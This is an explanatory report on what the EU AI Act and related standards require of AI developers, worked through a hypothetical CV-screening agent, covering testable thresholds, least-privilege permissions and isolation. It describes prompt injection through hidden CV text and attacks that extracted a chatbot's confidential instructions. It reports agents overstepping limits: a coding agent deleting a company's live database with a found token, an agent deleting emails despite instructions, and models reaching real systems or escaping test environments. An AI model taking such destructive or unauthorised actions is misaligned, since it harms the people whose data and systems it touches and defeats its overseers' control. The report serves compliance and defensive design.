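# What AI developers can be required to build into deployed systems: logging, override, fairness testing and the limits of each

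## What developers are asked to build, and by whom

An AI system is software that infers from its input how to produce a prediction, a recommendation, a text or a decision. Companies sell such systems to sort job applications, score borrowers and answer customers' questions. Lawmakers, standards bodies and buyers ask developers to make these systems keep a record of what they do and let a person override or stop them. They also ask developers to test whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others, and to keep it from doing certain things at all. Many of these demands appear in the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages.

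Many current systems run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text until it can answer questions, summarise documents and write prose. Its behaviour depends on a huge number of values set during training, rather than on rules written by a person, and slightly different wordings of the same request can produce different answers. An agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions through software tools, such as sending email.

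For example, a company might sell a system for screening job applications. Each month, the system reads and ranks 10,000 applications for 40 employers, emails the applicants and books interviews. The company buys the underlying language model from another company. Because the system sends email and makes bookings, it is an agent, though a limited one.

### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

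The AI Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work. The screening company is therefore the provider, and the 40 employers are deployers. The location of the company's offices matters little, since the Act covers providers outside the EU that sell into it.

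The supplier of the language model is instead the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. But the screening company answers for the whole screening system, including the part it did not make and usually cannot inspect. Article 25 therefore requires a written agreement between the two companies that specifies the information, technical access and other help the screening company needs in order to comply. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, added this requirement to the duties whose breach can bring a fine.

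A deployer can become a provider in three ways, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. An employer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose. A substantial modification is a change after release that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An employer that used a general office chatbot to rank applicants would meet the third condition. The chatbot's maker would then have to help the employer comply, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

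The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act's strict requirements apply to the second-highest level, "high-risk" systems. The highest level consists of nine practices that the Act bans outright, including emotion recognition in workplaces and, since the 2026 amendment, the generation of certain sexual images. The lowest covers systems that pose little or no risk. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that EU product law already regulates, or a safety component of one, where that law requires an assessment by an outside body. Or it may serve a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring or hiring. The Commission gives the example of software that sorts CVs for recruitment.

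The screening company very probably can't use the Act's exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm. The exemption covers, for instance, systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment, and the company might argue that its ranking only prepares the recruiter's decision. But a system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for instance as a worker, and it is hard to describe ranking named applicants by how well they suit a job as anything else.

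The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also list tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk examples, according to *Employment Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. Such a tool is still high-risk when a human takes the final decision if it materially influences that decision, as Angene (2026) notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that the draft covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, which makes it risky for the company to treat its emailing and booking functions as a separate, harmless product.

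The draft guidelines leave the provider to make the first judgement about whether its system is high-risk, under the supervision of national authorities. A seller that promotes its product for high-risk uses cannot avoid the classification by forbidding those uses in its terms of service. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, there is little room to dispute that a tool that ranks applicants is high-risk.

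### What Articles 9 to 15 require

Seven articles set out what a high-risk system must be like. In brief:

- Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system exists, to bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level, and to test the system against measures and thresholds that it has fixed beforehand.
- Article 10 requires training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and requires the provider to look for biases in them that could lead to discrimination.
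- Article 11 requires technical documentation, ready before the system goes on sale and up to date afterwards, from which an authority can judge whether the system complies.
- Article 12 requires that the system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 13 requires a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, with instructions that state its purpose, its accuracy and its known limitations.
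- Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee, which includes the ability to disregard or reverse an output and to halt the system in a safe state, a condition in which it does no further harm.
- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resilience against outsiders who try to manipulate the system.

Two qualifications apply to this list. Under Article 8, compliance depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so providers do not have to use techniques that have not been invented. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. Redesigning the ranking, for example, cannot reduce the risk that an employer decides whom to hire before seeing it.

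The employers have their own duties under Article 26. They must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system in operation, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. They must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. The provider writes the instructions but depends on the employers to follow them.

### When the duties start

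The high-risk rules were due to apply to systems such as the screening tool from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems, meaning those used for the purposes listed in Annex III, must now comply from 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

The European Union explained in the preamble that the technical standards meant to show providers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and assessment arrangements. These are harmonised standards, European technical standards that give a product that follows them a legal presumption of meeting the matching requirement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards from the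 two European standards bodies in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, which Article 17 covers, so a team designing logs or an override button still had no harmonised standard to follow for those features.

The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. The Commission had proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that Parliament and the member states' governments rejected that mechanism and chose fixed dates. If a provider plans to wait for all the standards before it begins, the deadline may therefore come first.

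If the screening company puts its product on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only if the design changes significantly after that date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which matters if one of the 40 employers is a city council.) How much protection this gives is unclear. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the trigger as a substantial modification, a term that the Act defines, but the wording of the amended article is "significant changes in their designs", with no list of what counts. Replacing the underlying language model might well count, and few companies that sell this kind of software will want to go years without doing so.

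### Demands from outside the Act

A company with no European customers still faces much the same demands. In the United States, they come from states and cities. New York City, for example, requires a bias audit of automated hiring tools, and some states require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Technical standards matter even where no law refers to them, because large customers often make them a condition of purchase.

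Developers often face requirements in contracts before any regulator takes an interest. An employer's legal department may ask for logs, a right to inspect test results and a promise that no applicant's data will leave the country. Language model suppliers also set conditions through usage policies, which list what customers may not do with the model, and a customer that ignores them can lose access. Some suppliers also publish policies about their own conduct, such as the tests they will run before releasing a new model. A company can change its policies much more easily than a parliament can amend a law, so a team that relies on a policy needs to know which version it has agreed to.

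The Act, a customer's contract and a city ordinance may therefore all require the screening company to build the same feature, such as a log of every ranking, though some may set stricter requirements than others.

### Duties of means and duties of result

Lawyers in France and other civil-law countries distinguish duties by strength. A duty of means requires someone to take adequate measures. A doctor, for example, owes a patient competent treatment, and has met that duty if the treatment was right, even if the patient does not recover. A duty of result requires someone to bring about an outcome, whatever measures they take. A courier who accepts a parcel owes its delivery. If the parcel goes missing, ordinary care is no excuse, though an earthquake might be.

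The AI Act does not explicitly distinguish duties to achieve a result from duties to make an effort, but its wording suggests which kind a duty is. Under Article 12, high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events". A system either has this function or lacks it, and a provider that left it out cannot defend itself by showing that it tried to comply. Under Article 15, systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. A single fault does not prove a breach of that rule, because an authority would have to consider what more the provider could have done.

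Some provisions mix the two. A provider can install and demonstrate the stop button in Article 14. The same article also requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The provider can warn overseers about this bias and design the screen to discourage it, but can't control how much attention a tired recruiter pays. A sentence in Article 15 that systems "shall be resilient" against outsiders who exploit their weaknesses looks like a duty of result, but the next sentence requires only security measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Without that qualification, it is hard to see how anyone could safely sell a product that runs on a language model.

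A company can also make its own duties stricter, sometimes by accident. If the law requires only reasonable efforts but the company promises in a sales brochure that its system "never" does something, a customer may hold the company to that promise.

Whether a developer can promise a limit or only work towards it depends partly on the wording of the law and partly on how the system enforces the limit. Suppose the screening company wants to assure employers that no rejection email goes out until a recruiter has approved it. Ordinary code can hold every email in a queue until then, whatever the model has written, and the company can test the queue and promise that it works. The company cannot make the same promise about keeping false statements about the job out of every email, although it can instruct the model, train it, filter its output and measure how often all this works. If each of the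 10,000 applicants receives one email a month and the limit fails once in a thousand emails, ten emails a month will contain a false statement. Recruiters might catch some of these if they read the emails before approving them, but they do not work for the screening company.

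## Turning a legal duty into a requirement that can be tested

Before engineers can test for the "appropriate" robustness the Act requires, their team has to turn that wording into a statement about its product that a test can show to be true or false. The team often has to choose the numerical threshold itself because the Act doesn't give one.

### From duty to test

An applicant might hide a line of white text in a CV telling the model to rank them first. If the model obeys, this is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in a document, email or web page as an instruction. The screening company can turn its legal duty into a test for this in five steps.

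1. Find the duty. Article 15 requires resilience against outsiders who try to manipulate the system, and applicants are outsiders with an obvious motive.
2. Find who controls the part that the duty concerns. The model's supplier determines how readily the model obeys stray text. The screening company determines what reaches the model, and can strip out invisible text beforehand. The employers control neither.
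3. Choose a measure, such as the share of CVs with hidden instructions that rank no higher than the same CVs without them.
4. Choose a threshold, say 95% of 500 test CVs.
5. Record the reasons for both choices, with the date and the name of whoever decided.

Article 9's rule that measures and thresholds be set before testing is sensible, because a team that sees the result first can easily persuade itself that the result is acceptable. The written reasons for a threshold are useful later, because the engineer who chose 95% may have left by the time an authority asks, say in 2029, why the company settled for that figure.

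### Three kinds of requirement

Some requirements need no threshold at all. It depends on what makes them hold.

A company can enforce some requirements with ordinary code, access rights or hardware outside the model, regardless of what the model outputs. It tests these like any other software, and a single failure is a bug to fix. Other requirements depend on how the model behaves. For these, the company can only measure how often the model fails in a given set of cases and decide how high a failure rate to accept. A third group depends on the people who use the system. The company can design the screen well and write clear instructions, but the employers' staff decide what happens next.

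Six requirements for the screening system sort as follows.

| Requirement | Kind | What the company can show |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection email leaves before a recruiter approves it | Enforceable outside the model | The mail server refuses unapproved messages in every test |
| Every ranking leaves a log entry | Enforceable outside the model | The number of entries matches the number of rankings |
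| Hidden instructions do not raise a CV's rank | Measurable as a rate | Share of test CVs that gain nothing from them |
| Emails make no false statements about the job | Measurable as a rate | Error rate in a checked sample |
| A different name on the same CV does not change its rank | Measurable as a rate | Differences in rank between paired CVs |
| Recruiters consider an application before rejecting it | Dependent on people | Time spent on each application, and how often recruiters overrule the ranking |

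Rewording a requirement or slightly redesigning the product can move the requirement from one kind to another. The company can't guarantee that the model will never misstate a salary. But if ordinary code copies the salary from the employer's form into a fixed line of the email, and the model writes only the rest, that line will match the form every time. This approach works less well for requirements about what people do. Code can keep the reject button disabled until the recruiter has opened the application, but it can't ensure that the recruiter reads it.

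### Why the Act gives no numbers

Article 15 asks for an "appropriate" level of robustness, and Article 10 tells providers to examine their data for "possible biases". Neither article says how robust a system must be, which groups to compare or how large a difference counts as bias. One number could hardly serve for every high-risk use, since a failure rate that is tolerable in a tool that sorts CVs might be intolerable in one that controls a power grid. It would also go out of date. Article 8 ties compliance to the generally acknowledged state of the art, which a draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), defines by what people currently and generally accept as good practice. The definition does not necessarily include the latest experimental research. (CEN and CENELEC are the two European standards bodies that the Commission asked to write standards for the Act.)

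Systems that write text are harder to test because they often have no list of correct answers. If a program sorts photographs into cats and dogs, anyone can count its correct answers, and the only dispute is about how many are enough. A model that writes emails can't be scored this way. Bias is even harder to measure. The usual measures of fairness compare an outcome, such as who gets an interview, across groups, but a paragraph of advice may have no such outcome, and the unfairness may lie in its tone.

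Even a company that follows the finished standards will probably have to choose many of its numbers itself. The draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". StandICT.eu's catalogue entry for the draft on bias, *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, describes the draft as covering, among other things, bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system".

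### Where the Act's wording fits generative systems badly

The fullest attempt to turn Articles 8 to 15 into tests for systems that generate text comes from Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*. They asked of each article whether an engineering team could implement it as written for a system that runs on a language model. They argue that the drafters had predictive systems in mind, which give the same answer to the same input and choose among a limited set of answers. They found seven mismatches:

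- Data governance (Article 10). The same question can produce different answers, and a system that looks up documents as it runs works from a different input each time. Good control of the training data no longer settles what the system will do.
- Records of training data (Articles 11 and 53). A company that builds on another company's model does not hold the data behind it.
- Continuous risk management (Article 9). A new prompt or a rebuilt document collection can change the system's behaviour while the model stays the same, and neither clearly counts as a substantial modification.
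- Human oversight (Article 14). An agent can look up information, score a risk and make a recommendation in under two seconds, faster than anyone could intervene.
- Robustness (Article 15). The range of possible outputs has no limit, so no obvious score exists.
- Foreseeable risks (Article 9). Large models sometimes acquire abilities that nobody predicted from smaller ones, and a provider cannot list the risks of an ability it does not know about.
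- Fairness (Article 10). Bias in a text can lie in how cautious it is, or in how firmly it recommends something.

Paul and Nandy do not claim the list is complete. They included only mismatches that current open-source tools can check, and left out, for instance, how much detail a log needs when the same input can produce different outputs.

Some of these mismatches are easier to fix than others. An agent's speed prevents human oversight only if the provider lets it act immediately, and the screening company's email queue shows that the provider can make it wait. Paul and Nandy propose that irreversible actions wait for a person's approval, that reversible actions of moderate risk go ahead and be reviewed later, and that people check only a sample of the rest. The problem of unforeseen abilities has no such fix. Paul and Nandy can only suggest testing the system for new abilities every month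 and reassessing it if one turns up.

### Forty-three checks and a rule for thresholds

Paul and Nandy wrote 43 automated pass-or-fail checks. Seven concern data, five the system's output, seven human oversight, nine robustness, eight risk management and seven logging. Some run before release, some determine whether a release may go ahead, and others run while the system is in use. Each check produces a record that names the article it relates to. One of the simpler checks computes a digital fingerprint of the system's document collection and compares it with the fingerprint from the last assessment. If they differ, the team has to reassess the system, even if the model hasn't changed.

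The fairness check replaces the vague idea of biased framing with eight things a computer can measure: how positive the advice is, the balance of words about caution and opportunity, the amount of hedging, the number of direct instructions, the reading level, the density of claims, the frequency of disclaimers or refusals, and the number of specific figures. The tester holds a request fixed, changes one detail about the person, such as age band or region, and compares the answers. The system passes if none of the eight measures shows a statistically significant difference, after a correction for running eight tests at once. With few test requests, only a large difference will reach significance, so a provider can improve its chance of passing by testing less. The procedure, as Paul and Nandy describe it, sets no minimum number of requests.

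For robustness, they propose a formula:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerated loss)

The baseline is the level of robustness the provider claimed in its technical documentation. The tolerated loss is how far below the baseline the provider will let the system fall. The floor is the lowest level acceptable in the system's field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. The provider records all three with their sources.

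Suppose the screening company claims in its documentation that 97% of CVs with hidden instructions gain nothing from them. It tolerates a drop of two percentage points, to 95%, and has found a defensible floor of 94%. The threshold is the higher of the two, 95%, so in a test with 500 such CVs, at least 475 must gain nothing from the hidden instructions. A new version that scores 470, or 94%, fails even though it meets the floor. If the company had claimed only 90%, subtracting two points would have given 88%, so the threshold would have been the 94% floor and the same version would have passed.

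A lower claim therefore makes the test easier, but only down to the floor. The rule is only as strict as that floor, and a company may struggle to find a published benchmark that resembles job applications with hidden text. The rule also doesn't account for chance. A version that actually resists 94% of such attacks would reach 475 out of 500 about one time in five. A careful team would use more test cases or require a score somewhat above the threshold.

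Paul and Nandy add a second check, which tests whether the threshold is no lower than the floor. A threshold calculated with the formula always passes, so the check is useful only when someone enters a threshold by hand.

### Two systems under test

Paul and Nandy tried the checks on two systems that companies were already using and compared the results with a manual audit by lawyers and engineers.

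The first system was a chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field and counted as high-risk under the Act's entry for assessing creditworthiness. It answered 12,000 queries a day with the help of 84,000 documents. The manual audit had found eight problems, and the automated checks found the same eight:

- The company rebuilt the document collection without reassessing the system. Over six weeks and three rebuilds, the share of answers with made-up content rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions.
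- The company did not log the setting that controls how much answers vary at random, so two customers could receive contradictory advice and nobody could tell why.
- Staff reviewed 50 answers a day, or 0.4%, far too few to detect a 5% drop in quality with 95% confidence.
- Nobody had tested the chatbot against attack. In 200 attempts, 23% succeeded in extracting its confidential instructions and 8% in getting advice it was supposed to refuse.
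- The company had trained the model further on 42,000 question-and-answer pairs from experts, but could name the source of only 67% of them. The remainder came from a contractor with no documented quality process.
- Nobody had tested for bias. In 500 queries that differed only in what they implied about the customer, three of the eight measures varied significantly, above all the balance between caution and opportunity and the strength of the recommendation.
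- The risk register listed 14 risks. None concerned the model's ability to reason through regulations in several steps, which it had acquired in the further training.
- The team had changed the prompt three times in eight weeks without a compliance review.

The second system wrote 3,500 marketing items a day. The checks again matched the manual audit, with four findings. The texts lacked the machine-readable mark that Article 50 requires to show that AI wrote them. Descriptions of beauty products varied with the implied customer on two of the eight measures. The company had trained the system on 18 months of its old advertising copy without recording which kinds of customer or product dominated it. The safety filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful texts, but in a test with 150 prompts it let through 34% of claims that were literally true but misleading.

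The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours. The automated one took 18, including 14 that people spent reading the failures, but those 18 hours almost certainly don't include writing the 43 checks and several hundred test questions. A company with one product might not make up that time quickly, though it would save time at every later audit.

The matching findings show that, in two systems, the checks can find what a competent auditor finds. They don't show that the auditors were right, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that a "failure" here means a departure from their own reading of the Act. Paul and Nandy don't report whether they wrote the checks before or after they saw the auditors' findings, so the perfect score deserves some caution. They also report that the attacks on the chatbot breached its robustness threshold, but they don't give the threshold or the three numbers behind it.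 This omission is strange, because they argue that such numbers should be in the open. It is also unclear what baseline they could have used, since the company had never tested the chatbot against attack.

Paul and Nandy also overstate the legal stakes. They describe three of the findings as violations that trigger penalties, but two of these concern duties for high-risk systems. They expected those duties to apply from August 2026, and the EU has since postponed them. The marketing system was never high-risk, so Articles 10, 11 and 15 do not apply to it, and only the missing mark could be a breach.

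### Dividing the duties between model maker and system builder

The screening company cannot say what text its supplier trained the language model on, and Paul and Nandy read the Act as not requiring it to. Article 53 requires the model's maker to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the Commission. The company that builds on the model relies on that summary, supported by the written agreement that Article 25 requires between the two companies. It documents only what it controls, which is the data it used to train the model further and the documents the system looks up as it runs. Paul and Nandy call the company that builds on the model a deployer, but note that further training can make it a provider, which the screening company already is.

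The two companies can divide the paperwork more neatly than the responsibility. If the supplier's model ranks women lower than men with the same experience, the screening company's product is discriminatory, even if the supplier's summary is complete.

The screening company also cannot easily tell whether the summary is true. Paul and Nandy's check confirms only that the summary exists and that a computer can read it. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) describes verifying information from suppliers as an open problem, especially where confidentiality prevents the buyer from looking at the data. The company can at least test the model on its own CVs, and for most of its duties those results will be more useful than an account of the supplier's training data.

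Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the division between providers and deployers "collapses" when a company builds an agent on someone else's model. In their example, a deployer takes a freely available model, puts it in a loop that lets it act repeatedly, and connects it to a live database. This fundamentally changes how far the system can act on its own, and they argue that the Act gives no clear way to decide who is liable for the result. They also argue that nobody can foresee an agent's intermediate steps, which undermines rules built on intended purpose and foreseeable misuse.

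The first problem has a fairly clear answer for the screening company, which is the provider of the system it sells. The answer is less clear if an employer connects that system to its own personnel database and the system starts to use salary histories in its ranking. Whether that makes the employer a provider depends on whether the connection is a substantial modification, which the two companies could dispute. The second argument goes too far. A developer chooses an agent's tools, even though it cannot predict the order in which the agent will use them, and an agent with no access to a payment system cannot make payments. Osmond and Jego make much the same point themselves when they criticise the UK's data protection regulator. They write that if an agent reads personal data it did not need, a developer failed to restrict its access.

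### Where the harmonised standards stand

The screening company would have less to justify if it could follow a harmonised standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews a published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to comply only once it is listed, and an authority that thinks the provider does not comply has to prove it.

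Only the standard on quality management has got that far. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it took legal effect on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The standard covers how a provider organises its work, so it will not specify how many hidden instructions the screening company's product must resist.

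The standards closer to the product were still drafts in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. They include standards on risk management, bias, datasets, cybersecurity, human oversight and logging. The risk management draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months after the due date in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*. The entry forecasts publication on 30 March 2027. In Germany the comment period ran until 11 November 2026, according to its standards body, DIN (2026).

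If the Commission lists the risk management standard as quickly as it listed the one on quality management, in about three months, providers will have it from around the end of June 2027, five months before the high-risk duties begin on 2 December. The schedule could slip again, although the two bodies adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to save time. One measure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), allows a standard to skip the usual final vote. In the meantime, a team can use the draft's vocabulary and procedure, but the draft may change and gives no legal protection.

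### Developers who mark their own work

The company writes the test, sets the pass mark and chooses which benchmark determines the minimum. For a hiring tool, Article 43 does not require an outside body to check the result before the product goes on sale. A company that wanted an easy pass could use crude attacks that any model would resist, and the 43 checks would then produce orderly records of a test that was too easy.

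Paul and Nandy reply that someone makes these choices anyway. If the number stays in an auditor's head or deep in a script, nobody can challenge it. Once the company has declared 95% and given its reasons, an employer's lawyers can ask why a competitor promises 98%, and an authority can reject the floor as too low. When courts and standards bodies settle on better numbers, the company only has to change a setting.

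The reply is good, but it works only for people who can see the numbers, and a rejected applicant probably never will. A percentage is also of little use without details of the test, since 95% against clumsy attacks may be worse than 85% against skilled ones. The company has a fair reason not to publish its test CVs, because doing so would show applicants what to try, but it could still share them in confidence with employers and authorities.

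Outside readers would also help with an error that no threshold can catch. Marino and Lane point out that an automated check can pass a system that breaks the law because nobody gave the check all the relevant facts. Paul and Nandy similarly accept that a pass certifies only what the checks cover, and that their eight measures of bias will miss any bias that shows up elsewhere.

Leaving the choice to standards bodies would raise a similar question about who decides. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, reports that in January 2025 a complainant pressed the Commission on the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and on the range of experts in the committee that writes the AI standards. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the Ombudsman calls on the Commission to make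 that process more open. Even a fully open process would not settle the screening company's threshold, because the draft on risk management lets the provider decide what levels of risk are acceptable.

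## Limiting what the system is able to do

A development team can begin with the requirements that ordinary code can enforce, by limiting what the system can do. The guiding principle is least privilege, which means that a program should have only the authority its job needs. It comes from a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. They wrote about conventional software, but the principle matters even more for an agent because its steps are harder to predict.

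Saltzer and Schroeder also proposed that a system should refuse whatever nobody has expressly allowed, check every request, and require more than one party for a sensitive action. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) applies these principles to a team of agents that handles a small firm's invoices. Each agent runs in its own compartment on seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what all the others can reach). One agent can approve payments and another can make them, so neither can pay anyone alone. The agent that reads suppliers' emails can do nothing else, so it cannot transfer money even if an email contains an instruction to do so.

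### Six kinds of limit

A program proves its identity with a credential, often a token, a long string of characters that it sends with every request. Anyone who holds the token can do everything it allows. The screening company can create, for each employer, a separate token that opens only that employer's applications and expires after an hour. Then, while the system is ranking applicants for a bakery, nothing in a CV can make it fetch a bank's files.

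The company also chooses which tools to connect to the agent. A general email tool, which accepts any address and any text, could send applicants' data anywhere. A narrower tool accepts an application number and looks up the address itself, so it can email only that applicant. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones. If someone forgets to list a permitted action, the agent can't do part of its job and somebody complains, but forgetting to forbid an action leaves a gap that may go unnoticed.

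Caps limit how much damage a permitted action can do. Each of the 40 employers receives 250 applications in an average month, or about 12 per working day. A cap of 60 emails a day per employer leaves room for a busy week, and if a fault sends everyone the wrong email, at most 60 go out per employer that day. A cap on spending with the language model's supplier limits the bill from an agent stuck in a loop. Alhindi gives each agent a fixed allowance of processor time and deducts the time a tool uses from the allowance of the agent that called it, so an agent that floods a shared tool with requests uses up only its own time.

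The approval check for rejection emails belongs in the code of the email tool, which looks in a database for a recruiter's approval and blocks the email if there is none. The agent must not be able to write to that database, or it could approve its own emails. The approval should also apply only to the exact text the recruiter saw, which the tool can verify with a digital fingerprint. Otherwise the agent could get one draft approved and send another.

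Instead of deleting a record immediately, the tool can hide it and leave the deletion to a separate program that runs some days later, which gives people time to undo a mistake. People can't recall a sent email in the same way, so the nearest equivalent is to hold it for an hour before sending it.

Network rules can limit what the system connects to. The part that reads CVs needs to reach only the applications database and the language model's supplier. Many CVs link to the applicant's own website. If the system could open these links, it would read whatever the applicant had put there, and it could leak other people's data by adding it to a web address it visits. Blocking everything except the database and the supplier prevents both, but the system will then miss some genuine portfolios.

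### The screening system's permissions

Put together, these limits give the screening system a short list of powers.

| Task | What the code allows | Harm ruled out | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading applications | Only those for the vacancy in hand | Fetching another employer's applicants | Misreading a CV |
| Ranking | Writing a rank and the reasons for it | Altering a CV or marking an applicant as rejected | An unfair or manipulated rank |
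| Emailing | Only the address on the application, up to 60 emails a day per employer, and rejections only with a recruiter's approval | Mass mailings, emails to outsiders, unapproved rejections | A false statement about the job |
| Booking interviews | Only times the recruiter has offered, one per applicant | Reading or changing the rest of the recruiter's calendar | Inviting the wrong applicant |
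| Deleting | Nothing, since a separate program removes old applications | Loss of applications through the agent | Mistakes in the separate program |
| Using the internet | Only the language model's supplier | Opening an applicant's links, sending data to unknown sites | A leak at the supplier |

The company can test each row by attempting an action that should be impossible, such as sending an email to an address that appears on no application. It can reasonably promise employers everything in the third column if it repeats the tests whenever the software changes. It can't promise that the harms in the fourth column will never happen. Of these, the false statement and the manipulated rank are most likely to cause trouble.

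### A written rule is not a permission

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage their bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system. When it found a credential that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It used a token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. A single request deleted the live data in nine seconds, and the backups appeared to be lost too. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

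ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cases from a British accountancy body, reports that the agent afterwards quoted one of its written rules, which forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool that programmers use to track changes to code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover a deletion at a hosting company, although any employee would have understood its purpose. An access token that could change only web domains would have blocked the deletion even if nobody had thought to write a rule against it.

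Crane emphasizes the agent's "confession", in which it listed the rules it had broken. A language model will write such a text when asked, so the confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, and the token and the request are better evidence.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to the whole account. Crane had complained that Railway offered no narrower kind. Abdelwahab replies that it did offer tokens limited to a single project, but admits that this option was not obvious when creating a token. Railway also recovered the data. It keeps backups at another site, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

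Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours when a person clicked the delete button on its website, but deletions requested through the API, the interface other programs use, took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to the API, which an agent is more likely to use.

Some limits would have helped PocketOS more than others. A token with narrow permissions would have prevented the deletion, and a delay would have made it easy to reverse. A confirmation box might have achieved little, because an agent can type "DELETE" as easily as a person can. Crane therefore asks for confirmation by a method that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message. Crane also complains that Railway did not limit the rate of destructive requests, but a rate limit would not have blocked a lone request.

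Crane concludes that system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, are "advisory, not enforcing". ICAEW reports a supporting case in which an agent called OpenClaw deleted a Meta researcher's emails despite an instruction to confirm before acting. Instructions are still worth writing because a model follows them most of the time.

### Isolation needs testing too

Permissions only protect people if they are set correctly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four occasions on which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems. All four happened during tests of the models' hacking skills. An outside partner had built the tests, and they ran without the usual safeguards. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration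 mistake had left the connection open.

One model recognised that its target was a real company but went ahead, assuming the company was part of the exercise because the exercise network could reach it. Anthropic calls this reckless. The incident also shows that an accidental opening is dangerous, because an agent may treat whatever it can reach as something it is allowed to use.

Anthropic did not find the earliest incident, from January 2026, until August. A first search, through about 141,000 records of test runs, had missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and had a model review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. That search found no further cases as serious as the four.

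Checking beforehand takes far less work. Before each run, a small program inside the isolated area can try to contact several outside addresses, and the run starts only if every attempt fails. The screening company can do the same from the part of its system that reads CVs. It should repeat the check regularly, because engineers change network settings for many reasons and may not know that a safety promise depends on them.

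Such a check would not catch every escape. Alhindi describes a case from July 2026 in which OpenAI's models left a test environment through a flaw in the environment's only permitted exit, a program that fetched software packages. The screening system also has a permitted exit, its connection to the language model's supplier, which the company has to secure separately.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But it calls isolation only one of several necessary layers of defence, and says the models should have behaved properly even with the connection open. A further incident supports that view. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave one of the same models internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions in that test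 too.

### Prompt injection and the wrong use of a valid permission

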